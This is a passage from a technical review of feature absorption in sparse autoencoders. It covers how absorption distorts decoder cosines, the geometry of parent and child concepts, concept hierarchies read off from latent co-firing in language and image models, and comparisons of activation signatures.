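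The two measures sometimes move together. As Jin and colleagues increased the strength of C²R from 0.1 to 10, the average cosine fell from 0.29 to 0.08 and the absorption rate fell from 0.19 to 0.04. But the average cosine isn't a general measure of absorption. It covers every latent in the dictionary, while the absorption rate covers only first letters, and even complete absorption of a first letter may leave a cosine of about 0.1. An SAE trained to keep its decoder directions apart can also have a low average cosine without its parent latents becoming equally reliable.

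C²R pairs each latent with its nearest neighbour by decoder cosine and weights the penalty by the square of that cosine. Even if the "short" and S latents were nearest neighbours, a cosine of 0.12 would give a weight of only 0.014. The fall in absorption must therefore come from pairs with more similar directions, or from an indirect effect of the penalty on the rest of the dictionary.

### Encoder–decoder asymmetry as a detector

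Chanin and colleagues suggested another way to find absorption from the weights. In their toy models, absorption makes a latent's encoder and decoder directions differ, so a mismatch between the two might reveal it. They cautioned that the mismatch could have other causes. No published work seems to have tested how well the mismatch identifies absorbed latents in a language model.

In the construction, the cosine between a latent's own encoder and decoder directions is $1/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ for both parent and child, and it falls from 1 to 0.71 as absorption increases. Hedging affects the two directions in roughly the same way, so it should leave this cosine near 1.

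Encoder and decoder directions match much less closely in trained SAEs than in the toy model's unabsorbed latents. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) measured this cosine in two public collections to find out whether encoders and decoders carry different information. In Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, it averaged about 0.8 per layer, but only about 0.55 in early layers. In SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, it was well below the Gemma values throughout. The average latent in these collections therefore has a mismatch comparable to that of a heavily absorbed latent in the toy model, whether or not it is involved in absorption. Much of this mismatch could come from superposition, since an encoder has to avoid responding to other features whose directions overlap with its own.

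The signal from a single absorbed child may also be very weak. If the child's feature is $m$ times as strong as the parent's, the parent's encoder has to subtract only $1/m$ of the child's direction to keep the parent's latent inactive. The cosine between the parent's encoder and decoder is then $m/\sqrt{1+m^2}$, which is 0.99 for a case like "short". The child's encoder and decoder have the same cosine.

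Many absorbing children could add up to a larger mismatch in the parent. With $n$ perpendicular children that occur one at a time, the parent's cosine becomes

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+n/m^2}}.$$

The 65,000-latent TopK dictionary described earlier has an average of 79 absorbing latents per letter. If all 79 were like the one for "short", the letter's main latent would have a cosine of about 0.68. That is below the typical Gemma value but above the average in early layers, so a fixed cutoff would fail to separate absorbed parents from ordinary latents.

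A useful test would compare latents within the same layer, using letters whose absorption rates are already known. It would also need to check whether the parent's encoder subtracts the children's directions specifically, because a low cosine alone doesn't show which directions the encoder subtracts.

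## How similar a parent and a child should look

The two-feature construction assumes that parent and child are perpendicular, so any decoder cosine above zero counts as an error. Whether it is one depends on what a latent for "dog" should represent.

### Two readings of a child concept

"Dog" could mean only what distinguishes dogs from other animals. On this difference reading, a dog has two separate features, "dog" and "animal", and their directions should be perpendicular. Their relation should appear in their activations, with the "animal" latent active whenever the "dog" latent is. The faithful dictionary, at δ = 0, fits this reading.

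"Dog" could also mean the whole concept, including being an animal. Its direction then contains "animal", so a high cosine between "dog" and "animal" is correct. If the shared and distinctive parts are equally strong, the whole concept points along $f_1 + f_2$, as a completely absorbed child's latent does, and its cosine with "animal" is 0.71.

If an SAE's "dog" latent has the direction $f_1 + f_2$, which includes the "animal" direction $f_1$, the "animal" latent can't also fire fully on dogs. The decoder adds up the contributions of active latents, so it would output $f_1 + (f_1 + f_2)$, which counts "animal" twice. The two latents' shares of $f_1$ must sum to one, so the parent-child relation can appear in how often the latents fire together, in how similar their directions are, or partly in each, but not fully in both.

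### Hierarchical orthogonality

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, derive a geometry that contains both readings. They study the last step of a language model, which takes the dot product of a context vector with a vector for each token in the vocabulary. A larger dot product makes the token more likely to come next. Adding a vector $v$ to the context vector therefore changes the log odds between two tokens by the dot product of $v$ with the difference between the two token vectors.

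Park and colleagues require that adding the vector for "animal" make animal words more likely without changing anything else, such as the odds of "dog" against "cat". Both words must therefore have the same dot product with the vector. All animal words share this positive value, and with a suitable choice of origin all other words have a dot product of zero. The shared value also gives each concept vector a length, so subtracting one concept from another is meaningful.

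Write $a$ for the "animal" vector and $d$ for the "dog" vector. The difference $d - a$ represents being a dog rather than some other animal. Adding $a$ must not affect that choice, so

$$a \cdot (d - a) = 0.$$

Under hierarchical orthogonality, the parent's vector $a$ is orthogonal to $d - a$, the part of the child's full vector $d$ that distinguishes it from the parent. This means that $a \cdot d = |a|^2$, so the cosine similarity between parent and child is $|a|/|d|$. It is about 0.71 when the distinctive part is as long as the parent's vector.

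The argument requires a way of measuring angles that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently. Park and colleagues approximate this by whitening, which rescales the space so that the token vectors vary equally in every direction.

"The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models" reports a test of this prediction on Gemma 2B, a predecessor of Gemma 2 2B, with 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet. The cosine between the parent and the child-minus-parent difference was close to zero, but it was far from zero when a random category replaced the parent. Adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" to the context embedding raised the log odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average. It changed the log odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2 across pairs.

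Park and colleagues suggested, without testing it, that the whole-concept directions for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" may be hard for SAEs to disentangle because they overlap heavily, whereas the differences between them are cleanly separated and just as interpretable.

### How much of the orthogonality is arithmetic

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, reports the same pattern for emotions, nonsense categories and even untrained token vectors. It attributes the pattern to whitening and high dimension. If a space has at least as many dimensions as there are tokens, whitening can make all the token vectors perpendicular to one another. Any invented hierarchy then passes the test, provided that each category's vector is the average of its tokens' vectors. The critique's worked example uses sums instead, for which the parent–child relation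 fails.

The averages pass the test because the parent's words include the child's. Suppose a parent has $N$ words, $n$ of them also belong to the child, and all the word vectors are perpendicular to each other and equally long. Then the child's average vector minus the parent's is exactly perpendicular to the parent's, and the cosine between the two averages is $\sqrt{n/N}$. A child with half of its parent's words would have a cosine of 0.71 even if the words were otherwise unrelated.

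Park replied with a further control, shuffling the vectors among the words to destroy their meaning but keep the overlap between categories. The orthogonality survived, as the arithmetic predicts. The researchers then estimated each category from its own random 70% of words, so that the child's words were no longer a subset of the parent's. Only the real vectors stayed close to orthogonal. Overlap therefore can't account for the whole result, and animal words must share something beyond being on the same list.

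Park and colleagues found that the cosines in Gemma were no longer close to zero without whitening. Researchers normally train SAEs on unwhitened activations and compare decoder directions in the same space, so the correct cosine between those directions is not necessarily zero, even on the difference reading.

### Measurements on WordNet pairs

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that Park and colleagues' result is also limited to the final layer and to single-token concepts. Most SAEs, however, are applied to intermediate layers.

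Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, measured hierarchical concepts across 44 trained models, 25 for images and 19 for language. They represented each concept by the average of its members' activation vectors, after whitening, and took parents, children and siblings from WordNet. As a control, they replaced the parent with a random unrelated concept. The last column of the table below gives the values for a toy family in which each child's vector is the parent's vector plus a perpendicular vector of equal length, specific to that child.

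| Cosine between | Parent as reference | Random concept as reference | Toy family, parent as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child and reference | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Child minus reference, and reference | 0.00 | −0.71 | 0 |
| Child minus reference, and sibling minus reference | −0.30 | 0.73 | 0 |

The first two rows match the toy family almost exactly. Given the orthogonality, a cosine of 0.72 means that the distinctive part is on average about 0.96 times as long as the parent, so assuming equal strength is reasonable for these averages. A "dog" latent with a cosine of 0.71 to "animal" could therefore accurately reflect how the average dog vector relates to the average animal vector.

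The match is compatible with two readings. The network may store "dog" as one feature for the whole concept, or it may have separate, perpendicular features for "animal" and for what is distinctive about dogs. An average over dogs includes every feature that dogs share, so in the second case it would contain both features and give the same cosine. The measurement also involves no latents, so it can't show whether absorption has occurred in any dictionary.

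The value 0.72 is an average over layers and pairs, so it is not right for every pair. A child whose distinctive part is much stronger than its parent has a much lower cosine with that parent, as "short" does with "starts with S". The zero in the second row is also an average. In the four models for which Shang and colleagues show individual pairs, the values spread symmetrically around zero.

The third row differs from the toy family, where the siblings' differences from their parent are perpendicular. Shang and colleagues interpret the −0.30 as siblings pointing away from each other, which makes them easier to tell apart. Averaging could also produce it. If a parent's vector is the average of its $k$ children, the children's differences from the parent must sum to zero. If those differences are equally long, the average cosine between pairs of them is $-1/(k-1)$, or −0.33 for four children.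 The random control doesn't rule this out, because an unrelated concept's average doesn't include the children.

The same problem affects a result in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (Nguyen, Ding and Vidal, 2026). The paper reports that in CLIP, a model that places images and text in one space, the difference between a child and its parent is nearly orthogonal to the parent. But it defines each parent as the average of its children, which forces the dot products between these differences and the parent to average zero.

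### An explanation from word co-occurrence

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive a similar geometry without requiring concept vectors to do anything in particular. They start from the fact that words close together in the WordNet tree tend to appear near each other in text. Their measure is

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)},$$

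where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ appear close together, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities. It approximates pointwise mutual information when the two words co-occur at close to the chance rate. On average it falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between the words in the tree, as $\alpha e^{-\beta s}$ for $s$ steps.

This matters for geometry because word2vec, an older method that gives each word one vector, learns vectors whose dot products approximate $M_{ij}$. For regular trees, Nava and Wyart prove that the leading directions of variation first separate broad branches, such as plants and animals, and then finer ones, such as birds and fish. They found this pattern in word2vec vectors and in Gemma 2B's token vectors, where the match with the theory was much closer than for shuffled words.

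They also applied Park and colleagues' test to vectors built from the fitted exponential alone. Even without noise, the differences were nearly, but not exactly, perpendicular to the parent.

This can happen with one parent word and two child words. Suppose β = 1.235, the value Nava and Wyart use for a tree of organisms, and each word's dot product with itself is 1. The dot product is then 0.29 between the parent and each child, and 0.08 between the children. If the average of all three words represents the parent category and one child word represents the child category, the cosine between the categories is 0.66. Subtracting the parent category from the child category gives a vector whose cosine with the parent category is −0.04.

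If we instead represent the parent with the vector for its word, those two cosines become 0.29 and −0.60. The near-orthogonality therefore holds for the category "animal" but not for the word "animal", and a latent trained on text could correspond to either.

Park and colleagues derive exact orthogonality from what a concept vector should do when added to the context. Nava and Wyart argue that approximate orthogonality needs no mechanism specific to hierarchy, because pairwise word statistics produce it. Park and colleagues did not expect training to produce exact representations either, so the two sides differ mainly about the cause. Nava and Wyart show that co-occurrence is enough to produce the pattern in word2vec, but they leave open how training produces it in the transformers behind current language models.

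On either account, the true cosine between a parent and a child in a trained network need not be exactly zero. A decoder cosine of 0.05 between them could therefore result from absorption or accurately reflect the network's geometry.

### Whether the relation survives absorption

Sparsity favours directions that each represent a whole concept. Nguyen and colleagues encountered this when designing a dictionary for explaining images. With whole-concept directions, the sparsest explanation of a cat picture would be just "cat". They used differences between concepts instead, so that the explanation becomes "animal", plus what distinguishes mammals from other animals, plus what distinguishes cats from other mammals. To recover such explanations reliably, they supplied the hierarchy in advance and searched it one level at a time. A standard sparse search over the same dictionary did not use the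 levels and found the correct path less often. An ordinary SAE is not given a hierarchy, and its training objective rewards the shorter explanation.

One can therefore argue that absorption only changes how the parent concept is represented. The parent's direction is still in the reconstruction at full strength, and the language model can still use it, as it did to spell "short". On this view, a researcher who finds that "dog" and "animal" don't fire together could still find their relation in the decoder directions.

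The defence works for the child's latent but not for the parent's. Even if the "dog" latent correctly represents the whole concept of a dog, the "animal" latent still fails to fire on some text about dogs.

The cosine between decoder directions also holds less information about the relation than joint firing does. "Animal" fires whenever "dog" does, but not the reverse, which shows that "animal" is the more general concept. A cosine can't show this because it is the same in both directions. Park and colleagues' geometry can identify the parent because its vector is shorter and is perpendicular to the difference between the child and parent vectors, but many SAEs fix all decoder directions at length one. After that rescaling, a completely absorbed pair with a cosine of 0.71 has a cosine of −0.38 between the difference and the parent, so the orthogonality test fails even when the original vectors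 fit the geometry perfectly. Restoring the lengths would take information beyond the decoder directions, such as typical activation strengths.

The strongest objection is that absorption is uneven within trained dictionaries, as the first-letter results show. Researchers could use the whole-concept reading throughout and compare children by cosine if every child absorbed its parent completely, or use the difference reading and joint firing if none did. In a mixed dictionary, they will misjudge the children that have absorbed their parent if they apply the difference reading, and the other children if they apply the whole-concept reading. They can't tell from a single cosine which reading applies, because partial absorption, complete absorption by a stronger child and a real similarity between the features can all produce the same value.

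## Errors in concept hierarchies read off from latents

Researchers who arrange latents in a hierarchy usually start from activation coverage, because joint firing can show which of two concepts is more general. Absorption removes true links from this hierarchy, and latents that fire too widely add false ones.

### From coverage to a tree

Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, build a hierarchy for images. They train a Matryoshka SAE on small patches of each image, encoded with a version of CLIP. Their score for latent $i$ as a parent of latent $j$ is

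$$C_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{p \,:\, i \text{ and } j \text{ fire}} z_j(p)}{\sum_{p \,:\, j \text{ fires}} z_j(p)},$$

where $z_j(p)$ is the activation of latent $j$ on patch $p$. This is coverage, with each firing of the child's latent weighted by its strength. Latent $i$ becomes a parent of latent $j$ if the score reaches a chosen threshold. The links include parts as well as kinds, so "turtle shell" can be a child of "turtle" just as "leatherback turtle" can. Scoring whole images could make "field" a parent of "cow" merely because cows often stand in fields, which is why the researchers use patches.

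Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, use the same score with a threshold of 0.9 and then clean up the result:

1. Ignore latents that fire on fewer than 20 of the 500,000 images used to build the hierarchy.
2. Remove small groups, in which the top latent has fewer than five descendants.
3. Remove any latent whose children make up at least 5% of the dictionary, because such latents often fire on nearly everything.
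4. Delete a direct link between two latents if a longer path already connects them.

Another common score is masked cosine similarity, the cosine between two latents' activations on only the inputs where the child's latent fires. In the two-feature construction, both activations are constant on those inputs, so the masked cosine stays at 1 for every absorbed share δ below 1. Like coverage, it does not reveal absorption before the parent's latent stops firing. Cao and colleagues tried four versions of this score and got the most coherent pairs from one that records only whether each latent fires.

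### True children that the rule misses

After complete absorption, the parent's latent fires on none of the child's inputs, so coverage is zero, and a threshold low enough to accept the pair would accept every pair in the dictionary. After partial absorption, coverage falls by the share of the child's inputs on which the parent's latent doesn't fire. At a threshold of 0.9, the link between the two concepts is lost once that share exceeds a tenth.

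Weighting by the child's strength can make this worse. Suppose the parent is present at strength 1 on every input, and the child has strength 1 on 80% of its inputs and strength 3 on the rest. With δ = 0.4, the parent's latent has an activation of 0.6 on the weaker inputs. On the stronger ones, the encoder subtracts 1.2 from 1, so the parent's latent does not activate. Plain coverage is 0.80, but the weighted score is only 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or 0.57, because the parent's latent is inactive on the inputs where the child's latent is most active.

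A missing link can also put a concept in the wrong place. Suppose the "poodle" latent absorbs "dog" but not "animal". The "animal" latent still fires on all dogs, including poodles, but the "dog" latent does not fire on poodles. In a faithful dictionary, the clean-up would delete the direct link from "animal" to "poodle" because a path runs through "dog". Here that path is missing, so the direct link stays and the tree shows "poodle" as a sibling of "dog".

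*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) predicts that larger dictionaries will eventually recover the lost parents. In its model, small SAEs learn one latent for a whole family, medium-sized ones learn a latent for each combination of parent and child, and sufficiently large ones learn the parent and its children separately. The supporting proof covers families with one parent and two children, only one of which is active at a time.

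The available measurements show the opposite trend. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption kept increasing with width in dictionaries of up to a million latents, which fits the prediction only if even those dictionaries are medium-sized by the theory's definition. Dorrell's optimality condition also counts against the prediction for SAEs with an L1 penalty, because it rules out a faithful nested pair at any dictionary size.

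### Latents that pass as parents of everything

A parent latent that fires more often tends to have higher coverage. In one of their SAEs, Cao and colleagues found a latent that fired on 20% of test tokens and had no recognisable meaning on individual tokens. Its decoder direction was close to the direction in which the network's activations vary most. Most of the rarer, interpretable latents had perfect coverage with it, so the rule would make it the parent of many unrelated concepts.

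Frequency alone can't explain those perfect scores, because a latent that fired at random on 20% of tokens would cover only about 20% of another latent's firings. The SAE's design may be partly responsible, since it lets a latent fire only when its assigned parent does. But false parents also occur in SAEs without that constraint. In a Matryoshka SAE, Cao and colleagues found a coverage of 0.98 between a parent and child with unrelated meanings.

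A parent latent can also gain a false child without firing widely. Cao and colleagues' latent for time words gained one by firing weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat". It also has at least two true children, including one for "Monday". The false child's coverage is perfect, so raising the threshold wouldn't remove it. The weighted score wouldn't help either, because it discounts weak activations of the child latent, and here the parent's activations are weak.

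*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* offers some evidence on how common false parents are. It pooled 269,580 latents from 36 SAEBench dictionaries and paired each child latent with the smallest latent that fires on at least 70% of the child's tokens, as its parent. For a sample of pairs, a language model described both latents and applied the descriptions to new tokens, to test whether the child's concept was a kind of the parent's.

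| Share of tokens on which the parent fires | Pairs tested | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 40 | 70% |
| 1–10% | 37 | 32% |
| Over 10% | 37 | 3% |

For example, latents for Reuters and CNN came under a latent for news media. But 87% of children had a parent in the bottom row. At these rates, no more than about 12% of all the links would be genuine. The samples are small and every token appeared in the same kind of spelling prompt, so the overall rate could be quite different in ordinary text. But the difference between narrow and wide parents is too large to be due to sampling chance, and control parents of the same size never passed.

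Changing the sparsity reduces one error but increases the other. In the TopK dictionaries with 65,000 latents, a threshold of 0.9 would reject many true children at an L0 of 40, because the parent's latent is often inactive. At an L0 of 640, the parent's latent hardly distinguishes one letter from another, so the rule would accept nearly all the true children of S but also many latents for words that start with other letters.

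Coverage still carries some information. When Cao and colleagues ranked candidate children by coverage, those near the top more often had a parent whose decoder direction was closely aligned with the child's concept. For pairs with perfect coverage, the absolute decoder cosine averaged 0.044 in one of their own SAEs and 0.060 in a TopK SAE, compared with about 0.03 for random directions in the same 768-dimensional space. The two-feature construction predicts low cosines for pairs without absorption, but false pairs would also lower the average. Either way, keeping only links with a high decoder cosine would discard most of these pairs, including true ones.

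### Hard and soft absorption in image models

Grandien and colleagues wanted a way to judge a hierarchy without knowing the correct one, and set out seven requirements. Each latent should be interpretable, children should be more specific than their parents, and siblings should resemble one another. The other four requirements concern activations:

- **Activation implication.** The parent's latent should fire whenever the child's does. The score is plain coverage.
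- **Activation dominance.** When both latents fire, the parent's activation should usually be at least as strong as the child's. The score is the share of joint firings on which it is.
- **Conditional correlation.** The parent's activation should rise with its children's. The score is the rank correlation between the parent's activation and that of its most active child, over inputs where at least one child fires.
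- **Frequent refinement.** A parent should often fire together with at least one of its children.

They call absorption hard when the parent's latent stops firing on the child's inputs, and soft when it still fires but weakens as the child's activation grows. Soft absorption is close to what Karvonen and colleagues call partial absorption, but these scores need no labelled concept or probe.

In the two-feature construction at δ = 0, both latents have an activation of 1 on the child's inputs, so the dominance score is 1. Any absorption lowers the parent's activation to 1 − δ and leaves the child's at 1 or above, so the score drops to 0. The score is also 0 without absorption if the child's feature is stronger than the parent's, as it is for "short". Grandien and colleagues accept that a child can reasonably be the stronger of the two on some inputs. For example, a model may have higher confidence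 that a picture shows an egg than that the egg came from a chicken.

For the correlation score, suppose the strengths of the parent and child features vary equally and have a correlation of $r$ on the child's inputs. If the parent's latent stays active, its activation is the parent's strength minus δ times the child's. The ordinary correlation between the two latents is then

$$\frac{r-\delta}{\sqrt{1-2r\delta+\delta^2}}.$$

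With $r = 0.5$, the score falls from 0.5 without absorption to 0.23 at δ = 0.3, zero at δ = 0.5, and −0.33 at δ = 0.8. A positive score can therefore occur even with substantial soft absorption. A negative score suggests absorption, unless one feature tends to weaken as the other strengthens in the network itself.

Grandien and colleagues trained six types of SAE, each with about 6,100 latents. TopK was the baseline, and the others were:

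- ArchMSAE, the Matryoshka design of Bussmann and colleagues.
- ActMSAE, a Matryoshka design that must reconstruct the input at several sparsity levels, from 64 active latents up to all of them.
- EWG-SAE, which divides the latents into groups with different sparsity penalties.
- MP-SAE, which selects latents one at a time to explain whatever the earlier ones left over.
- H-SAE, the design from *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, which gives each of 361 parents 16 children in advance.

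The table gives the size of the hierarchies for CLIP, averaged over three training runs.

| SAE | Latents in the hierarchy | Links | Number of levels | Latents at level 3 or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 3,011 | 3.7 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 2,641 | 2.7 | 3 |
| ArchMSAE | 1,012 | 1,683 | 3.0 | 2 |
| ActMSAE | 3,341 | 6,170 | 5.7 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 5,776 | 2.0 | 0 |
| MP-SAE | 0 | 0 | – | – |

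The TopK hierarchy covered about a third of the dictionary. Children were usually more specific than their parents, and siblings were similar to each other, but the hierarchy scored low on dominance, conditional correlation and refinement. Every SAE with a hierarchy had a positive average correlation, but each also had many parents with a negative correlation. Similar patterns appeared with DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images, and with the image representations inside Gemma 4 E2B, so the researchers attribute the problem mainly to how SAEs are trained.

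These scores can't show how many links hard absorption removed. Only pairs in which the parent's latent nearly always fires when the child's does pass the threshold of 0.9, so every hierarchy built this way has a high implication score. But the missing pairs affect the refinement score. In the earlier example of a parent with four children, the parent occurs with one of them on 80% of its inputs. If two of the children absorb it completely, they drop out of the hierarchy and the refinement score falls to 67%.

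For MP-SAE, the hierarchy depended heavily on the rule used to extract it. MP-SAE left only 6% of the variance in the CLIP embeddings unexplained, compared with 11% for TopK, but its latents with similar directions rarely fired together, so the coverage rule found no hierarchy. When Grandien and colleagues used masked cosine instead, they obtained a hierarchy with 504 latents. In that hierarchy, the parent's latent fired on only 12% of the inputs on which the child's fired, and the child was more specific than its parent in just 3% of pairs. The dominance score was still 0.94, because it considers only inputs on which both latents fire and so cannot detect hard absorption.

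ActMSAE did best among the SAEs that reduced the problem, with a deep hierarchy and parents that often fired with their children. Some of that depth may come from duplication, since about 1,700 of its latents had a Jaccard overlap above 0.5 with their closest sibling, most of them at the lower levels. H-SAE's design made parents and children fire together consistently, but soft absorption persisted and the parents were typically more specific than their children. Many of the children had no clear meaning.

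Even a link with high coverage and recognisable latents may not match a human category. One ActMSAE parent has children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables. CLIP learned from captions, so it probably grouped these images because they share the word "pool". The grouping could be a correct finding about how CLIP organises images, but it would be an error in a taxonomy of objects.

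### Whether absorbing latents are children

*A Geometric View* disputes the assumption, made so far, that the absorbing latent represents a child of the parent concept. It treats a concept as the set of inputs the concept applies to, and a latent as the set of tokens the latent fires on. One latent lies inside another if the second also fires on at least 70% of the first latent's tokens.

Using the first-letter test, the paper found 7,067 absorbing latents in 31 dictionaries. None lay inside its parent's latent, and only one contained it, so the paper calls absorption an overlap.

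Much of this result follows from the firing gap. An absorbing latent fires where the parent's latent doesn't, so if absorption is complete, its firing set can't lie inside the parent's. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) assumes this in its formal model of absorption, where the two firing sets are disjoint even though the features are perfectly nested. Finding that two latents aren't nested is therefore no evidence that their features aren't.

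The result isn't guaranteed, however, because a latent counted as absorbing if it replaced the parent on as few as three test tokens. It could have fired together with the parent on most of the others. No absorbing latent fired with the parent on 70% or more of its tokens, which suggests that absorption is rarely confined to a few cases.

Comparing the absorbing latents with each token's actual first letter avoids the problem, because that label has no firing gap. In the six TopK dictionaries with the most absorption, about half of the tokens these latents fired on didn't start with the letter. The firing gap can't explain this result, which is the paper's best evidence against the parent-and-child account. Many of the latents represent a word and its translations, such as "home", "hogar", "hjem" and "zuhause", which don't all start with H.

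But this comparison probably exaggerates the disagreement. First, it counts every token in the vocabulary once, whereas training depends on how often each token occurs. "Home" is far more common than "zuhause" in English text, so nearly all the occurrences of the concept that shaped the dictionary could start with H. Second, the comparison uses the human version of the parent concept. The network's version seems to be closer to "this letter near the start", which would include some of the "st" latent's other tokens, such as "estanding" and "isStatic".

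Some overlap would probably remain after both corrections, since "RestController" has its S in third place and "zuhause" doesn't begin with anything like an H. In the simplest toy models, even a few exceptions to the nesting sharply reduced absorption, so these models don't predict strong absorption in such cases. The mechanism can still apply to the inputs that two overlapping concepts share, where one latent represents both. Nesting is then a special case of overlap, and a tree would be the wrong structure for the other pairs even if every latent fired when it should.

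*A Geometric View* also tests whether nested human concepts have nested latents. It matched each of 1,628 concepts, such as "starts with T" and "starts with TW", to the smallest latent that fires on at least 70% of the concept's tokens. Of 58,104 pairs of nested concepts, counted across the 36 dictionaries, only 0.8% had latents nested in the same way. In 39% of pairs, both concepts had the same latent or equivalent ones. In 29%, neither latent lay inside the other, and in nearly all the rest, the larger concept had no suitable latent. The paper also reports that human hierarchies become less nested as the child concept gets smaller and L0 gets larger.

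These errors usually come from the choice of a latent for the child concept. The share of parent-child pairs in which neither latent lay inside the other rose from 12% for large children in sparse dictionaries to 63% for small children in dense ones. If absorption were the main cause, this share should fall as L0 rises, because denser dictionaries absorb less. The parent's latent also missed most of the child's tokens in only 1.5–22% of pairs. In one dictionary, the smallest latent covering words that start with "tw" was the one for W, so a tree would place these words under W instead of T. Dense dictionaries offer more latents that might cover a small concept by accident, which probably explains the trend.

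These mismatches occur more often than expected by chance. Among prefixes such as "tw", 27% had a latent that was not nested with the letter's latent, compared with 1.4% of random sets of the same size drawn from the letter's tokens.

A parent's latent can also miss a child's inputs for reasons unrelated to absorption. Some sparse ReLU dictionaries have no proper latent for a letter, which is why the plain miss rate barely correlates with the absorption rate. In other cases the network represents the letter only weakly. The parent's latent missed 84 Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber" that the probe classified correctly, and absorption explained only one of these misses. A low coverage score is therefore a reason to look for absorption only when another latent supplies the parent's direction on the missed inputs.

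## Errors when comparing signatures and whole dictionaries

Absorption also affects comparisons that involve many latents at once. Two inputs that share a parent feature can look less alike because the parent's latent doesn't fire on one of them, and two dictionaries for the same network can look different because only one has absorbed a feature.

### Overlap between signatures

Researchers usually compare two inputs' signatures by Jaccard overlap, the number of latents that fire on both inputs divided by the number that fire on at least one. For example, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses it to compare Serbian text in Cyrillic with the same text in Latin script, and an English text with its paraphrase.

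Suppose a faithful dictionary has latents for "animal", "cat", "dog", "poodle" and "beagle", and ignore all other latents. The word "animal" activates one latent and "dog" activates two, so their overlap is 0.5. If the "dog" latent has completely absorbed "animal", each word activates only its own latent and the overlap is zero.

When the words include dog breeds, absorption can change which words look most alike. In this table, the breeds' latents may absorb "dog", but the "animal" latent still fires on every word.

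| Words compared | No absorption | "Poodle" absorbs "dog" | Both breeds absorb "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poodle and beagle | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Poodle and cat | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

If only "poodle" absorbs "dog", a poodle's signature looks more like a cat's than like a beagle's. Its overlap with the cat's signature rises because the "dog" latent, which no longer fires for poodles, was one of the differences between them. The network's activation vectors are the same in all three columns.

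Real signatures are much longer, so each latent affects the overlap less. If two inputs activate 60 latents each and share 20, their overlap is 0.20, and silencing one shared latent on one of the inputs lowers it only to 0.19. Absorption therefore has a large effect only when it silences many shared latents. Partial absorption has no effect as long as the parent's latent still fires.

### Signatures and human categories

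Bolik and colleagues tested whether signatures group words as people do. They took words such as "hawk" and "penguin" from psychology studies of categories, put each one in a short neutral sentence, and recorded the latents that fired on it. They then clustered the words by signature overlap and compared the clusters with the human categories. As a baseline, they clustered the same words by the cosine similarity of the network's own activation vectors, which absorption can't affect.

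The table gives the agreement at the best layer. A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the human categories, and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Language model | Activation vectors | Signatures, range across SAE variants |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.47 | 0.38–0.46 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.49 | 0.39–0.47 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.44 | 0.37–0.47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.44 | 0.36–0.46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.27–0.44 |
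| GPT-2 small | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.29 |

Signatures beat the baseline in only four of the 35 SAE variants, all among the densest Gemma SAEs. For every Gemma model and dictionary width, the densest variant scored highest. Absorption could explain this pattern, since it is less common in denser dictionaries, but the pattern would probably appear without absorption too, because a longer signature gives a finer measure of overlap.

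In a second, more direct test of parent and child concepts, Bolik and colleagues checked whether the overlap between "bird" and each kind of bird matched human judgements of how typical that bird is. People consider a robin more typical than a penguin, for example. Uneven absorption would distort this ranking, because a kind of bird whose latent had absorbed "bird" would drop towards the bottom. The overlaps were almost unrelated to human judgements, but so were the cosines between activation vectors. The mismatch was already present in the network, so the test can't show whether the SAE added to it.

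### Latents that an adjective silences

A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so one might expect "yellow shovel" to keep the latents for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". Bolik and colleagues tested this by putting up to five adjectives before each of 200 nouns and comparing the latents that fired on the noun with and without them.

Typically, 20–60% of the noun's original latents stopped firing. The share rose with the number of adjectives, though the first adjective usually had the largest effect, and the share was often higher in deeper layers. Some loss is unavoidable in a TopK SAE, because a new latent can fire only if another stops. But some of the noun's latents also stopped firing in the Gemma SAEs, which have no fixed limit on how many latents can fire per token.

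Absorption would produce such losses if a latent for the more specific phrase fired in place of the noun's general latents. Bolik and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause. Their Gemma SAEs used Matryoshka training, which reduces absorption, yet showed broadly the same trends as the other SAEs.

This comparison is weaker than it sounds because the other SAEs were trained on different language models, and a difference between models could have hidden a difference between training methods. A cleaner test would train both kinds of SAE on the same layer of the same model and measure absorption in each. A better reason for doubt is that absorption requires a latent for the specific concept, and a dictionary of 16,000 latents is unlikely to have one for "yellow shovel".

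The researchers also considered interference, in which the adjective's directions happen to push the noun's latents below their thresholds. They simulated it by adding random combinations of decoder directions to the noun's activation vector. In the Gemma models, the simulated interference silenced a similar share of latents in some early and middle layers, but it didn't reproduce the rise with depth.

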